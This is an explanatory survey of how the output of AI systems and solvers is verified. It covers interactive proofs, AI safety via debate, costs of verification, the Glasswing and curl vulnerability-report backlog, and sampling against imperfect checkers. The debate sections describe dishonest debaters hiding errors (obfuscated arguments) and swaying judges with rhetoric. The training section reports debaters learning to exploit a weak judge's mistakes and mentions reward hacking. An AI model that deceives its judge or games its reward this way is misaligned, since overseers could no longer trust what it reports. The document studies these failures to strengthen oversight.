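Czerner and colleagues have adapted interactive proofs to the refutations that SAT solvers produce. In their protocol, ResCertify, a checker questions two provers that cannot communicate. The checker's time grows in proportion to the formula's length, even if the refutation is exponentially longer. They tested a prototype on formulas with up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses. The checker was several orders of magnitude faster than a conventional program that reads the whole refutation, but the provers took about 150 times as long as the solver PicoSAT.

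The checker cannot confirm that the two provers are separate, so Czerner and colleagues recommend such protocols for catching errors, not for defending against attackers. Interactive proofs have also been used in model checkers, programs that test whether a hardware or software design can ever enter a forbidden state. *iSMC* (2026) presents a model checker that certifies its results interactively.

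### Models that prove their own answers

Users can benefit from an interactive proof only if their generator can act as the prover. Amit and colleagues call a model "self-proving" if it gives an answer and then convinces a fixed checker that the answer is right. They measure how often a model succeeds on typical inputs, but the checker's soundness has to hold for every input and against every possible prover. A badly trained model can therefore waste the user's time but cannot make the checker less reliable.

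They trained a small model, with 6.3 million parameters, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The proof was two multipliers, like the −1 and 3 that certified the answer for 84 and 30.

| Training method | Correct answers | Answers proved correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not tested |
| Imitating accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Imitating accepted proofs, then rewards for acceptance | 98.9% | 78.3% |
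| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With the second method, the model was right almost 99% of the time but could prove only about 60% of its answers. A user who accepted only proven answers would have discarded more than a third of the model's output even though it was correct. Training the model on intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm removed most of this loss. The task needs only one message from the model, so the experiment tests whether a model can learn to supply certificates, but not whether it can withstand several rounds of questions.

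### Why human judgement breaks the method

In the last step of sum-check, the checker evaluated g(10, 7), although the original sum involved only zeros and ones. It could do so because it had a formula for g. If g had instead been a lawyer's verdict on whether each of four contracts was valid, the checker could not have done this step, because there would be no contract (10, 7) for the lawyer to assess.

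Complexity theorists model such a judge as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how it works. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that IP = PSPACE is false in general when computations can consult an oracle.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain the obstacle with a computation that queries a random oracle many times and gives the wrong result if even one of the oracle's answers is wrong. The checker would have to repeat every query, so the prover could not save it any work. They describe two exceptions. In one, the oracle is itself a low-degree polynomial, which allows methods like sum-check. In the other, the result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. In their most efficient protocol for this case, the checker makes only about 1/ε queries, or about 100 if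 ε is 1%, but the protocol is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

### Debate between two AI systems

A second prover with the opposite aim can also make up for the lack of a formula. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Each system tries to win by convincing the judge that its statements were more truthful and useful. Irving and his coauthors hoped that one system would expose the other's errors by narrowing the disagreement until the judge could settle it.

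In their example, Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and says 15 below 50 and 11 above. Bob knows that the second half has only 10, so he challenges the claim of 11, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After at most seven splits, she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 = 7 × 13, and Bob wins. For a range up to 10^100, the debate would take about 330 rounds, but the judge would still only do simple arithmetic and test one number.

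Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge under which the right answer wins if both debaters play perfectly. Unlike Shamir's theorem, this result still holds when the judge consults an oracle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that if a circuit with s gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read only log s + 3 bits of the debate. For a circuit with about a million gates, that is 23 bits.

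Perfect play may take unlimited computing power. To challenge the correct half of the range up to 10^100, Bob would have to know how many primes it contains, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 10^50 steps. They also rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole picture and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small image classifier. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when debaters did not choose the pixels. Unlike an argument in words, a revealed pixel cannot be false.

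### Errors that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. On physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew contained a mistake, but neither could find it. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test that it is composite, but neither knows its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors smaller than itself, and splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false. But anyone who could reliably pick a false one, round after round, could use the same method to factor the number.

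A judge might recognize this trick, since primality tests have well-understood proofs. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can say, "There must be a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it." In one honest argument, fewer than half of the steps filled about 30 boxes on a diagram, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to reach the right verdict.

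Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only conclusions that someone with the same computing power could verify. If the debaters run in polynomial time, the trustworthy conclusions are limited to the complexity class MA, which is like NP except that the checker may use random numbers and make rare errors. Debate therefore loses most of the advantage it seemed to have over ordinary certificates.

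### Writing out the whole argument

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out her entire argument, down to steps a person could judge. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. Alice could no longer argue that RSA-2048 has no factors, because she would have to write out far too many cases.

If the full argument has T steps, each debater's work is roughly proportional to T, while the number of human judgements stays constant. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The theorem makes several assumptions:

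- A complete argument exists, is short enough for Alice to write, and would convince a careful person who read all of it.
- Both debaters can predict how people would judge any step.
- People always give the same judgement on the same step.
- The judge and debaters can question separate copies of each debater that do not know what the other copies have said.

A second theorem allows judgements to vary. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and excludes one because she predicts that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters judge that study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. The theorem requires that changing the probability of every judgement by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ, for some number K. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate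 raises this percentage.

The number of judgements grows with K² rather than with the length of the argument, but it can still be huge. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement, although a tighter analysis might reduce this. In the worst case, K grows in proportion to T, and the method saves nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalized a version of this theorem in Lean.

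### Arguments that survive small errors

An argument that people could follow may be too long for any AI system to write out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) therefore returns to splitting claims step by step, but Bob now estimates the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false part. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part.

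Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts. Exactly one part is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The part Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and she gains little. She can no longer win by hiding an error where neither debater can find it.

Under the main theorem, an honest Alice can win if she can answer every question that arises and her argument is stable. Stability means that if each part has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of changing, for some modest number ρ. Bob can avoid losing to a dishonest Alice, on average across questions, even if her argument is unstable. He may need much more computing power than she does, because the bound on his work grows with q·2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. That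 factor is 128 for two parts and more than 10 billion for ten.

Suppose a claim is true if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. If an argument has 100 parts and needs all of them, one error ruins it, and ρ is 100. An honest argument can lose if it is unstable, so the protocol suits conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence better than long mathematical proofs.

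The first version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the corrected version in July 2026.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problems. Alice says which parts of her claim are true. Bob can either show that the claim depends too much on small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a part at random, with probabilities chosen to suit the argument. Suppose Alice falsely claims that most studies support her, and counts two thirds of them as supportive. She must have misreported at least one sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of those she counts, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a misreported one. If she counts only 50 of 99 studies as supportive,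 a single error could change the majority, and Bob can object that the claim is too fragile.

If Alice has to split her claim three times in this way, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a statement the judge can recognize as false. Over about 300 debates, he would catch her with 99% probability. If each split had 99 parts, checking everything would mean examining 99³ = 970,299 statements.

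This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. The researchers also proved that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgement as a black box. All these results assume the judge is right about the final statement.

### Experiments with real judges

The judge may still get that final statement wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most work on verifying AI output assumes the checker makes no mistakes, though a human reviewer may well make some. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) observes that a debater can expose a flaw and still lose if the judge does not recognize it as a flaw. The study added rhetorical strategies to debates with known right answers. It kept only debates in which the strategy had already swayed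 an AI judge, so it can reveal weaknesses but not how common they are.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. They asked participants to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and choose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken view of the general topic.

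| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one AI adviser arguing for an assigned side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate clearly helped people who read it, but their 57.6% accuracy is far from reliable checking, since guessing would get 50% right. Their accuracy on a related question also rose after a debate, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the statistical test gave no evidence that this was more than chance. The results for AI judges were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4's decline fell just short of statistical significance, and in most settings debate did not help AI judges nearly as much as it helped people.

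When groups of similar AI judges discussed a case, judges in the minority who were right gave up their answer more often than those who were wrong corrected theirs. In more diverse groups, the pattern reversed.

Other experiments suggest that debate helps most when the debaters can tell the judge something it doesn't already know. Carro and colleagues report that earlier studies found clear benefits when debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, and a 2026 study found that it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit on tasks whose answers researchers could verify independently. Such tasks are a useful test of the method, but debate is meant for tasks whose answers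 nobody can verify independently.

Researchers have also begun to use debate for training. In one 2026 experiment that Carro and colleagues describe, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another, debate training led to less reward hacking than standard training on feedback from an AI model. Reward hacking is when a model earns high scores without doing what its developers wanted.

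## When a check costs as much as producing the answer

A perfectly reliable check can still take as much work as producing the answer. How much work checking saves varies widely, even among problems that computers solve easily.

### Multiplying matrices and adding long numbers

Suppose a program multiplies two matrices, A and B, each a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and returns a matrix C. Each of the million entries of AB is a sum of 1,000 products, so the schoolbook method takes 10^9 multiplications. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper way to check C:

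1. Pick a column r of 1,000 random zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if steps 2 and 3 give the same column, and reject it otherwise.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes a million multiplications, so the whole test takes about 3×10^6.

For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the program returns 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 1), step 2 gives (41, 93) and step 3 gives (41, 94), so the test rejects C. With r = (1, 0), both steps give (19, 43) and the test misses the error, because the column that contains it is multiplied by 0.

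A single test misses a wrong C at most half the time. For any wrong entry of C, one number in r multiplies that entry's column. Changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results in the entry's row, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two values. Twenty independent tests all miss the error with probability at most 1/2^20, less than one in a million. They take 60 million multiplications, about a seventeenth of the work of computing AB.

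The saving is possible because computing C takes far more steps than reading it. That isn't true of the sum of two 900-digit numbers, which the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives as an example of a task where checking takes about as much work as solving. Adding the numbers takes about 900 steps, one per column. A reliable check has to read every digit of the answer, since any of them could be wrong, so it takes about as many steps as adding the numbers again.

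For some tasks, checking an answer takes longer than producing it. Wei points out that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

### Wei's criteria for a checkable task

Wei argues that the easier a task's answers are to check, the easier it is to train an AI model to do the task. He lists five properties that help:

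- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- It is possible to check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- It is easy to rank solutions from better to worse.

Someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer may be happy to wait a day for a check, and doesn't need it to rank answers. But they do need the check to be sound, meaning it never accepts a wrong answer. That is stricter than requiring its results to closely match answer quality. A check that occasionally accepts a wrong answer can still be good enough for training.

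Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, saying that any layperson can quickly verify whether it works properly. A layperson can see that the pages load, but not whether a stranger could read their private messages.

Wei also notes that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can quickly check a solution to a competition problem, and a good set of tests makes a program similarly easy to check. Someone has to produce the key or the tests first. That work is worthwhile if the same key will be used to check thousands of answers, as in training, but it doesn't help a user who needs one answer to a new question.

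### Certificates for 3SUM and shortest paths

For other problems, a certificate saves part of the work. Fine-grained complexity, which studies the exact exponents in running times, has two well-known examples.

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. If the answer is yes, the three numbers prove it. *Nondeterministic Extensions of the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis and Consequences for Non-reducibility* (Carmosino, Gao and colleagues, 2016) shows that a no answer also has a certificate, which takes only about n^1.5 steps to check.

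*On problems equivalent to (min,+)-convolution* (2017) explains the method, which also works on a tiny list such as 1, 4, 6, −12. The certificate consists of the prime number 7 and the claim that only one triple, 1 + 4 − 12 = −7, has a sum divisible by 7. A triple that added up to zero would also have a sum divisible by 7, so it would have to be on this list. The checker therefore confirms two things:

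- The listed triple does not add up to zero.
- The list is complete. The checker replaces each number with its remainder after division by 7, counts the triples whose remainders add up to a multiple of 7, and gets one, as claimed.

For long lists, the checker can count these triples using the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to multiply polynomials, instead of going through them one by one. There is always a prime near n^1.5 that leaves only about n^1.5 triples to list, so both parts of the check are fast.

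The other example is all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network of n points. The textbook method takes about n³ steps. Checking the certificates of Carmosino and colleagues takes about n^((3+ω)/2) steps, where ω is the best possible exponent for multiplying matrices. Since ω is known to be below 2.372, checking takes at most about n^2.69 steps.

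Many researchers assumed that no algorithm could beat n² for 3SUM or n³ for shortest paths by more than a tiny factor. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, using an algorithm that Claude had discovered.

| Problem | Textbook method | New algorithm | Checking a certificate | Checking with random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
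| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | n^1.5 | about n |
| All-pairs shortest paths | n³ | n^2.9995 | n^2.69 | about n² |

The last column is for checkers that also use random numbers and accept a small chance of error.

For a million numbers, n² is 10^12 steps. If only the exponents mattered, the new 3SUM algorithm would save about 1% of these steps, while checking a certificate would take 10^9 steps. In practice the algorithm saves nothing yet, because its running time also includes enormous constant factors.

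So checking still has a large advantage, but nobody has proved that it will last. If someone found a 3SUM algorithm that took n^1.5 steps, checking the certificate of Carmosino and colleagues would no longer save any work. Before October, a widely held assumption ruled out such an algorithm.

Shortest paths also show how a small change to a problem can defeat a fast check. Programs can find shortest paths with a variant of matrix multiplication that adds entries instead of multiplying them and takes the minimum instead of the sum. Freivalds's test doesn't work for this variant. Changing a 5 to a 7 in a sum changes the total, but the minimum of 3 and 5 is the same as the minimum of 3 and 7, so an error may go undetected. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list checking this product without a certificate as equivalent to shortest paths, meaning that either both problems have algorithms with an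 exponent below 3 or neither does.

### What an accepted answer costs

Suppose each candidate answer costs g to generate and v to check, and is right with probability p, independently of the others. A user with a perfect checker needs 1/p attempts on average to get a right answer, so the expected cost of an accepted answer is

(g + v) / p.

Suppose an AI model writes a software patch for $0.50, a programmer spends an hour reviewing it at $100 an hour, and one patch in five is good. An accepted patch then costs $100.50 / 0.2 = $502.50 on average. Making the model free would save only $2.50 of that, whereas halving the review time would save $250.

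If the programmer could write the patch alone in four hours, for $400, using the model would waste money. The model would save money only if more than about 25% of its patches were good. If a computer could do the whole check for one cent, an accepted patch would cost $2.55.

The formula assumes that right and wrong answers cost the same to check and that the checker makes no mistakes.

### The proof about Pythagorean triples

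Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) uses SAT solvers to show that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split into two groups with no triple inside either group, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot.

The whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple (three numbers with a² + b² = c²), and a computer can check such a split in a second. Proving that no such split exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,825 meant ruling out every possible split, and the proof fills almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte compressed certificate from which anyone can regenerate the proof.

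Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, then checked the result with a program that had itself been proved correct. This table gives the computing time for each check, in hours on a single processor core:

| Step | Original checker | Formally verified checker |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerate the proof | 13,000 | 12,200 |
| Convert it to a more detailed format | Not needed | 20,900 |
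| Check it | 16,000 | 62,600 |
| Total | 29,000 | 95,700 |

Finding the proof had taken about 35,000 hours. The original check therefore took about 83% as many hours as the search, and the formally verified one took almost three times as many.

These ratios depend on how good the search was. Heule and colleagues estimated that the search would have taken 300,000 hours with the solver's default settings, and they cut this to 35,000 by tuning the solver. A 29,000-hour check would have needed only about a tenth of the computing time of the slower search. Improving a generator can make checking a larger share of the total computing time, unless the improvement also shortens the proofs.

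The verified checker was slow but very simple, and its basic method fits in 25 lines of Python. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues kept it simple by first having an untrusted program list, for each new clause in the proof, the earlier clauses that imply it, in the right order. The checker therefore never has to search for them.

In a test on 280 proofs from SAT competitions, a fast, unverified version of the checker took 14 minutes to check the detailed proofs, while a standard checker took more than 30 hours to check them without the added detail. Adding the detail took about 78 hours, so the total work grew, though most of it now happened outside the trusted base.

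### The computer needed for the Fermat proof

Some checks also need equipment that few people have. Buzzard writes on Xena that he told Anthropic he could make no claims about its Fermat proof until he saw it compile, and that he managed to compile it only on a 96-core machine the company lent him.

He therefore depended on the company whose work he was checking. A dishonest company could in principle tamper with such a machine, so a fully independent check needs a computer that someone else controls.

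### Software flaws that AI finds faster than people can check

The scarcest resource in a check is often a person's time. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its AI models to find security flaws in important software. It reports flaws in open-source programs to the maintainers, the people who look after the code.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of these flaws. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed by 2 November and 4,866 more that maintainers had received (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). In the previous eight weeks, the models had produced 11,813 new findings, while the number marked as fixed had risen by only 15 (VulnCheck, 2026, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*).

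The figure of 217 undercounts repairs. Anthropic reported 629 patched flaws on the same date. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this number includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. This is still only about 12% of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic says it has reported.

A low number of repairs doesn't necessarily mean that checking is slow, because maintainers also have to write, test and release each patch. The earlier stages give clearer evidence. The models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security companies had reviewed 6,376 (17%) of them. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step".

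Sorting out repeated findings adds to the work. Between September and November, the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings, but VulnCheck interprets the rise as a sign that other people had found the flaws first while Anthropic's reports were waiting.

### Reviewers at curl and referees in mathematics

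The maintainers of curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations, have described the same problem as recipients of security reports. In September 2025 they were getting three or four reports a week. Seven experienced maintainers assessed them, which could take from hours to several days, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* by the project's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025). During a busy spell in October 2026, about ten reports arrived every day (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*).

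Early AI-written vulnerability reports were often nonsense. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) showed one that described a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. Although later reports were much better, higher-quality reports take more time to assess, according to the talk's slides. Maintainers can quickly dismiss a report about an imaginary function, but if the bug is real, they have to work out whether an attacker could use it. Once they have confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

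Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, rejects some people's advice that the maintainers ignore reports written with AI. Stenberg says the reports are typically accurate and some describe real vulnerabilities, so ignoring them would put users at risk.

The project has instead changed how it handles them. Since 26 October, people have had to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of past submissions were below high severity. Contributors may also have only two proposed code changes open at a time. Stenberg suspects some of them don't understand the changes their AI agents wrote. These rules spread the reviewing among more people and slow the supply of new code, but a careful review takes as long as before.

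Referees of scientific papers face a similar backlog. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, and around 55% came without Lean code, so people have to read about 400 of them. One expert spending a working day on each, which is fast for a research paper in mathematics, would need almost two years. By 12 November, three of the manuscripts had been retracted because of a sign error.

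The supply of reviewers may also shrink. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, describes research by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, who expect human checking to become the scarce resource as AI makes production cheap. People learn to check work partly by doing the work themselves in junior jobs, and AI is starting to take over those jobs.

### Can AI make checking cheaper?

AI models could also supply certificates or do some of the reviewing. The software researcher Martin Monperrus argues that people will never keep up with machines that write code and papers in seconds, so AI has to check that output too.

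This already works well for mathematics in Lean, where a referee can check only the theorem's statement and let a computer check the rest. Alman and Vassilevska Williams report that Claude verified the main results of their paper in Lean.

For software flaws, the evidence is mixed. On 5 November, curl's maintainers received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that they had signed up for. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the reports came with reproducers, which are inputs or programs that trigger the bug, and many included a suggested patch. VulnCheck reports the results for the first 34:

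- 19 were not vulnerabilities.
- 6 were vulnerabilities of low severity.
- 9 were still awaiting a decision.

Only about a quarter of the 25 decided cases were vulnerabilities, even though the reports came with reproducers, which are a kind of certificate. A reproducer proves that a program misbehaves, but not that an attacker could benefit. That depends on how people use the program and which inputs its developers have promised to handle safely. Some of the 19 cases that weren't vulnerabilities may still be ordinary bugs worth fixing.

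This is partly why curl's results look so much worse than Anthropic's figure of 94.2%, the share of findings that outside companies confirmed as real. Anthropic's figure includes real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, such as those outside the threats the project tries to guard against. It also covers only findings that the companies reviewed, whereas OSS Scanner leaves that review to the maintainers.

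Checking reports before sending them seems to help. KIberblick runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws that has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and 80% of those findings are now fixed. Its staff check each finding and attach reproducible evidence before reporting it to a maintainer. KIberblick says that this takes time and limits how many flaws it can report, so part of the work has moved from the maintainers to its staff.

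Large companies with their own security staff also seem to be coping better. In an early update on Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These figures show that more flaws are getting fixed, but they don't measure how much reviewing each one took.

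Catalini and his coauthors warn that an AI reviewer may share the generator's assumptions and so miss the same errors. An AI reviewer can still be useful as a filter before human review. Suppose that, in the patch example, it costs $1 per patch, passes every good patch and rejects 90% of the bad ones. Out of 100 patches, the programmer then reviews 20 good ones and 8 bad ones. The total cost is $50 for writing the patches, $100 for the AI reviews and $2,800 for the programmer's reviews. Each accepted patch costs $147.50, compared with $502.50 without the filter.

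Even a perfect filter could not bring the cost below $100, because the programmer would still spend an hour reviewing every good patch. The cost can fall below that only if the review takes less time or a certificate replaces it.

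## Repeated sampling against checkers that make mistakes

The formula (g + v) / p for the cost of an accepted answer assumes that the checker is always right, but many of the checkers that AI systems use are sometimes wrong.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can give many different answers to the same question if asked 100 times. Developers exploit this by sampling many answers and keeping one that passes a check. For code, the check is usually a set of tests. For other tasks, it may be a reward model, trained to score answers, or another language model that judges them. The simplest method is a majority vote, which keeps the most common answer.

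A system may fail to pick the right answer even when the model has produced it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that, with enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, produced at least one right answer to 98% of a set of competition mathematics problems. Majority voting picked the right answer for only about 43% of the problems.

### The share of accepted answers that are right

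Suppose a generator is right with probability p. The checker accepts a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so f is its false-positive rate. Out of all the answers, a share pt are right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

This table shows what happens to 100,000 answers if the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones:

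| Generator's success rate p | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 0.001 | 100 | 4,995 | 2% |

The same checker is fairly reliable on easy tasks and almost worthless on hard ones. To keep the share at 95% when p is 0.001, f would have to be about 0.00005, meaning the checker accepts only about one wrong answer in 19,000. To confirm with 95% confidence that a checker is this good, you would have to give it about 57,000 wrong answers and see it reject them all.

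*Odds Law* (2026) states the formula in terms of odds. When a checker accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by t/f. In the table, t/f is 20, so odds of 1 to 999 become 20 to 999. Acceptance by a second checker that was equally good and made unrelated mistakes would multiply the odds by 20 again, raising the share of accepted answers that are right from 2% to 29%.

If f is zero, every accepted answer is right, and halving t only doubles the number of attempts the user needs. A proof kernel has an f of zero, apart from the occasional bug, so it makes sense to try thousands of AI-written proofs and keep any that pass.

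### Why more attempts do not raise the share

Sampling more answers does not make up for a poor checker. Each attempt at a task is independent of the others, so an answer accepted on the hundredth attempt is no more likely to be right than one accepted on the first. Extra attempts only make it more likely that the checker accepts something.

Let s = pt + (1 − p)f be the chance that the checker accepts any one attempt. If the user keeps the first accepted answer out of at most N attempts, the chance of ending up with a right one is

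(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, this approaches pt/s, the share in the table, and never exceeds it. With p = 0.01 and f = 0.05, the checker accepts at least one answer within 100 attempts 99.8% of the time. The 100 attempts include a right answer 63% of the time, but the user ends up with one only 17% of the time.

In practice, the share of accepted answers that are right usually falls as attempts increase, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that half of a user's tasks have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0.001. With the same checker, 87% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are right, compared with 3% of those accepted on the eleventh, because by then nearly all the easy tasks are finished.

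Real tasks vary widely in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average mathematics problem on 27% of attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced a right answer to 96% of them. Iyengar calculates that the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same effect in answers collected for training. Human experts re-examined answers that a checker had accepted and found that more of them were wrong when the model had needed more attempts. AI judges underestimated how many were wrong.

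### Test suites as weak checkers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Both come with a few tests per task, and their extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, have many more. Models wrote at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. The original tests served as the checker, and a program counted as right only if it also passed the extended tests.

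Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and then fail the extended ones. Many weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited attempts. The formula predicts this pattern even if the tests catch the same share of every model's mistakes, because weaker models make more of them.

Tests catch a smaller share of a stronger model's mistakes. Iyengar found this on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and a third set of tasks, CodeContests. A developer therefore can't measure f on one model and assume it holds for the next. Suppose f is 5% for a model that is right 20% of the time and 15% for one that is right 80% of the time. The stronger model's accepted programs are still right more often, 96% of the time compared with 83%.

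Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They gave 1 point for a right program, subtracted a fixed penalty for a wrong one that passed, and gave 0 if nothing passed. With a penalty of 4, accepting a program is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. The best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though the scoring didn't penalize extra attempts. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to use the model at all.

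Many of the mistakes were ordinary. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list, and a program that wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or were too slow for large inputs. Programs that passed only the original tests also followed naming and formatting instructions less often than correct programs did.

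Humans wrote these tests, but AI systems often have to write their own. *Verification Trap* (2026) examines such a case, using programming tasks based on a false premise. A selector chose among 64 candidate programs by their results on model-written tests, and sometimes picked a wrong program when a correct one was available. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 barely changed how often this happened on HumanEval+. On MBPP, the largest number of tests reduced the rate by only 2.6 percentage points.

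A likely reason is that the tests contained the same mistake as the programs. Suppose a task description wrongly says that a list is already sorted. A model that relies on this description may write a program that works only on sorted lists, and then 30 tests that contain only sorted lists. The program would pass all the tests but fail in use when given an unsorted list.

### Combining several weak checkers

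If one checker is too weak, a developer can use several. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 reward models and AI judges in a system called Weaver. Weaver gives them different weights because some were much better than others.

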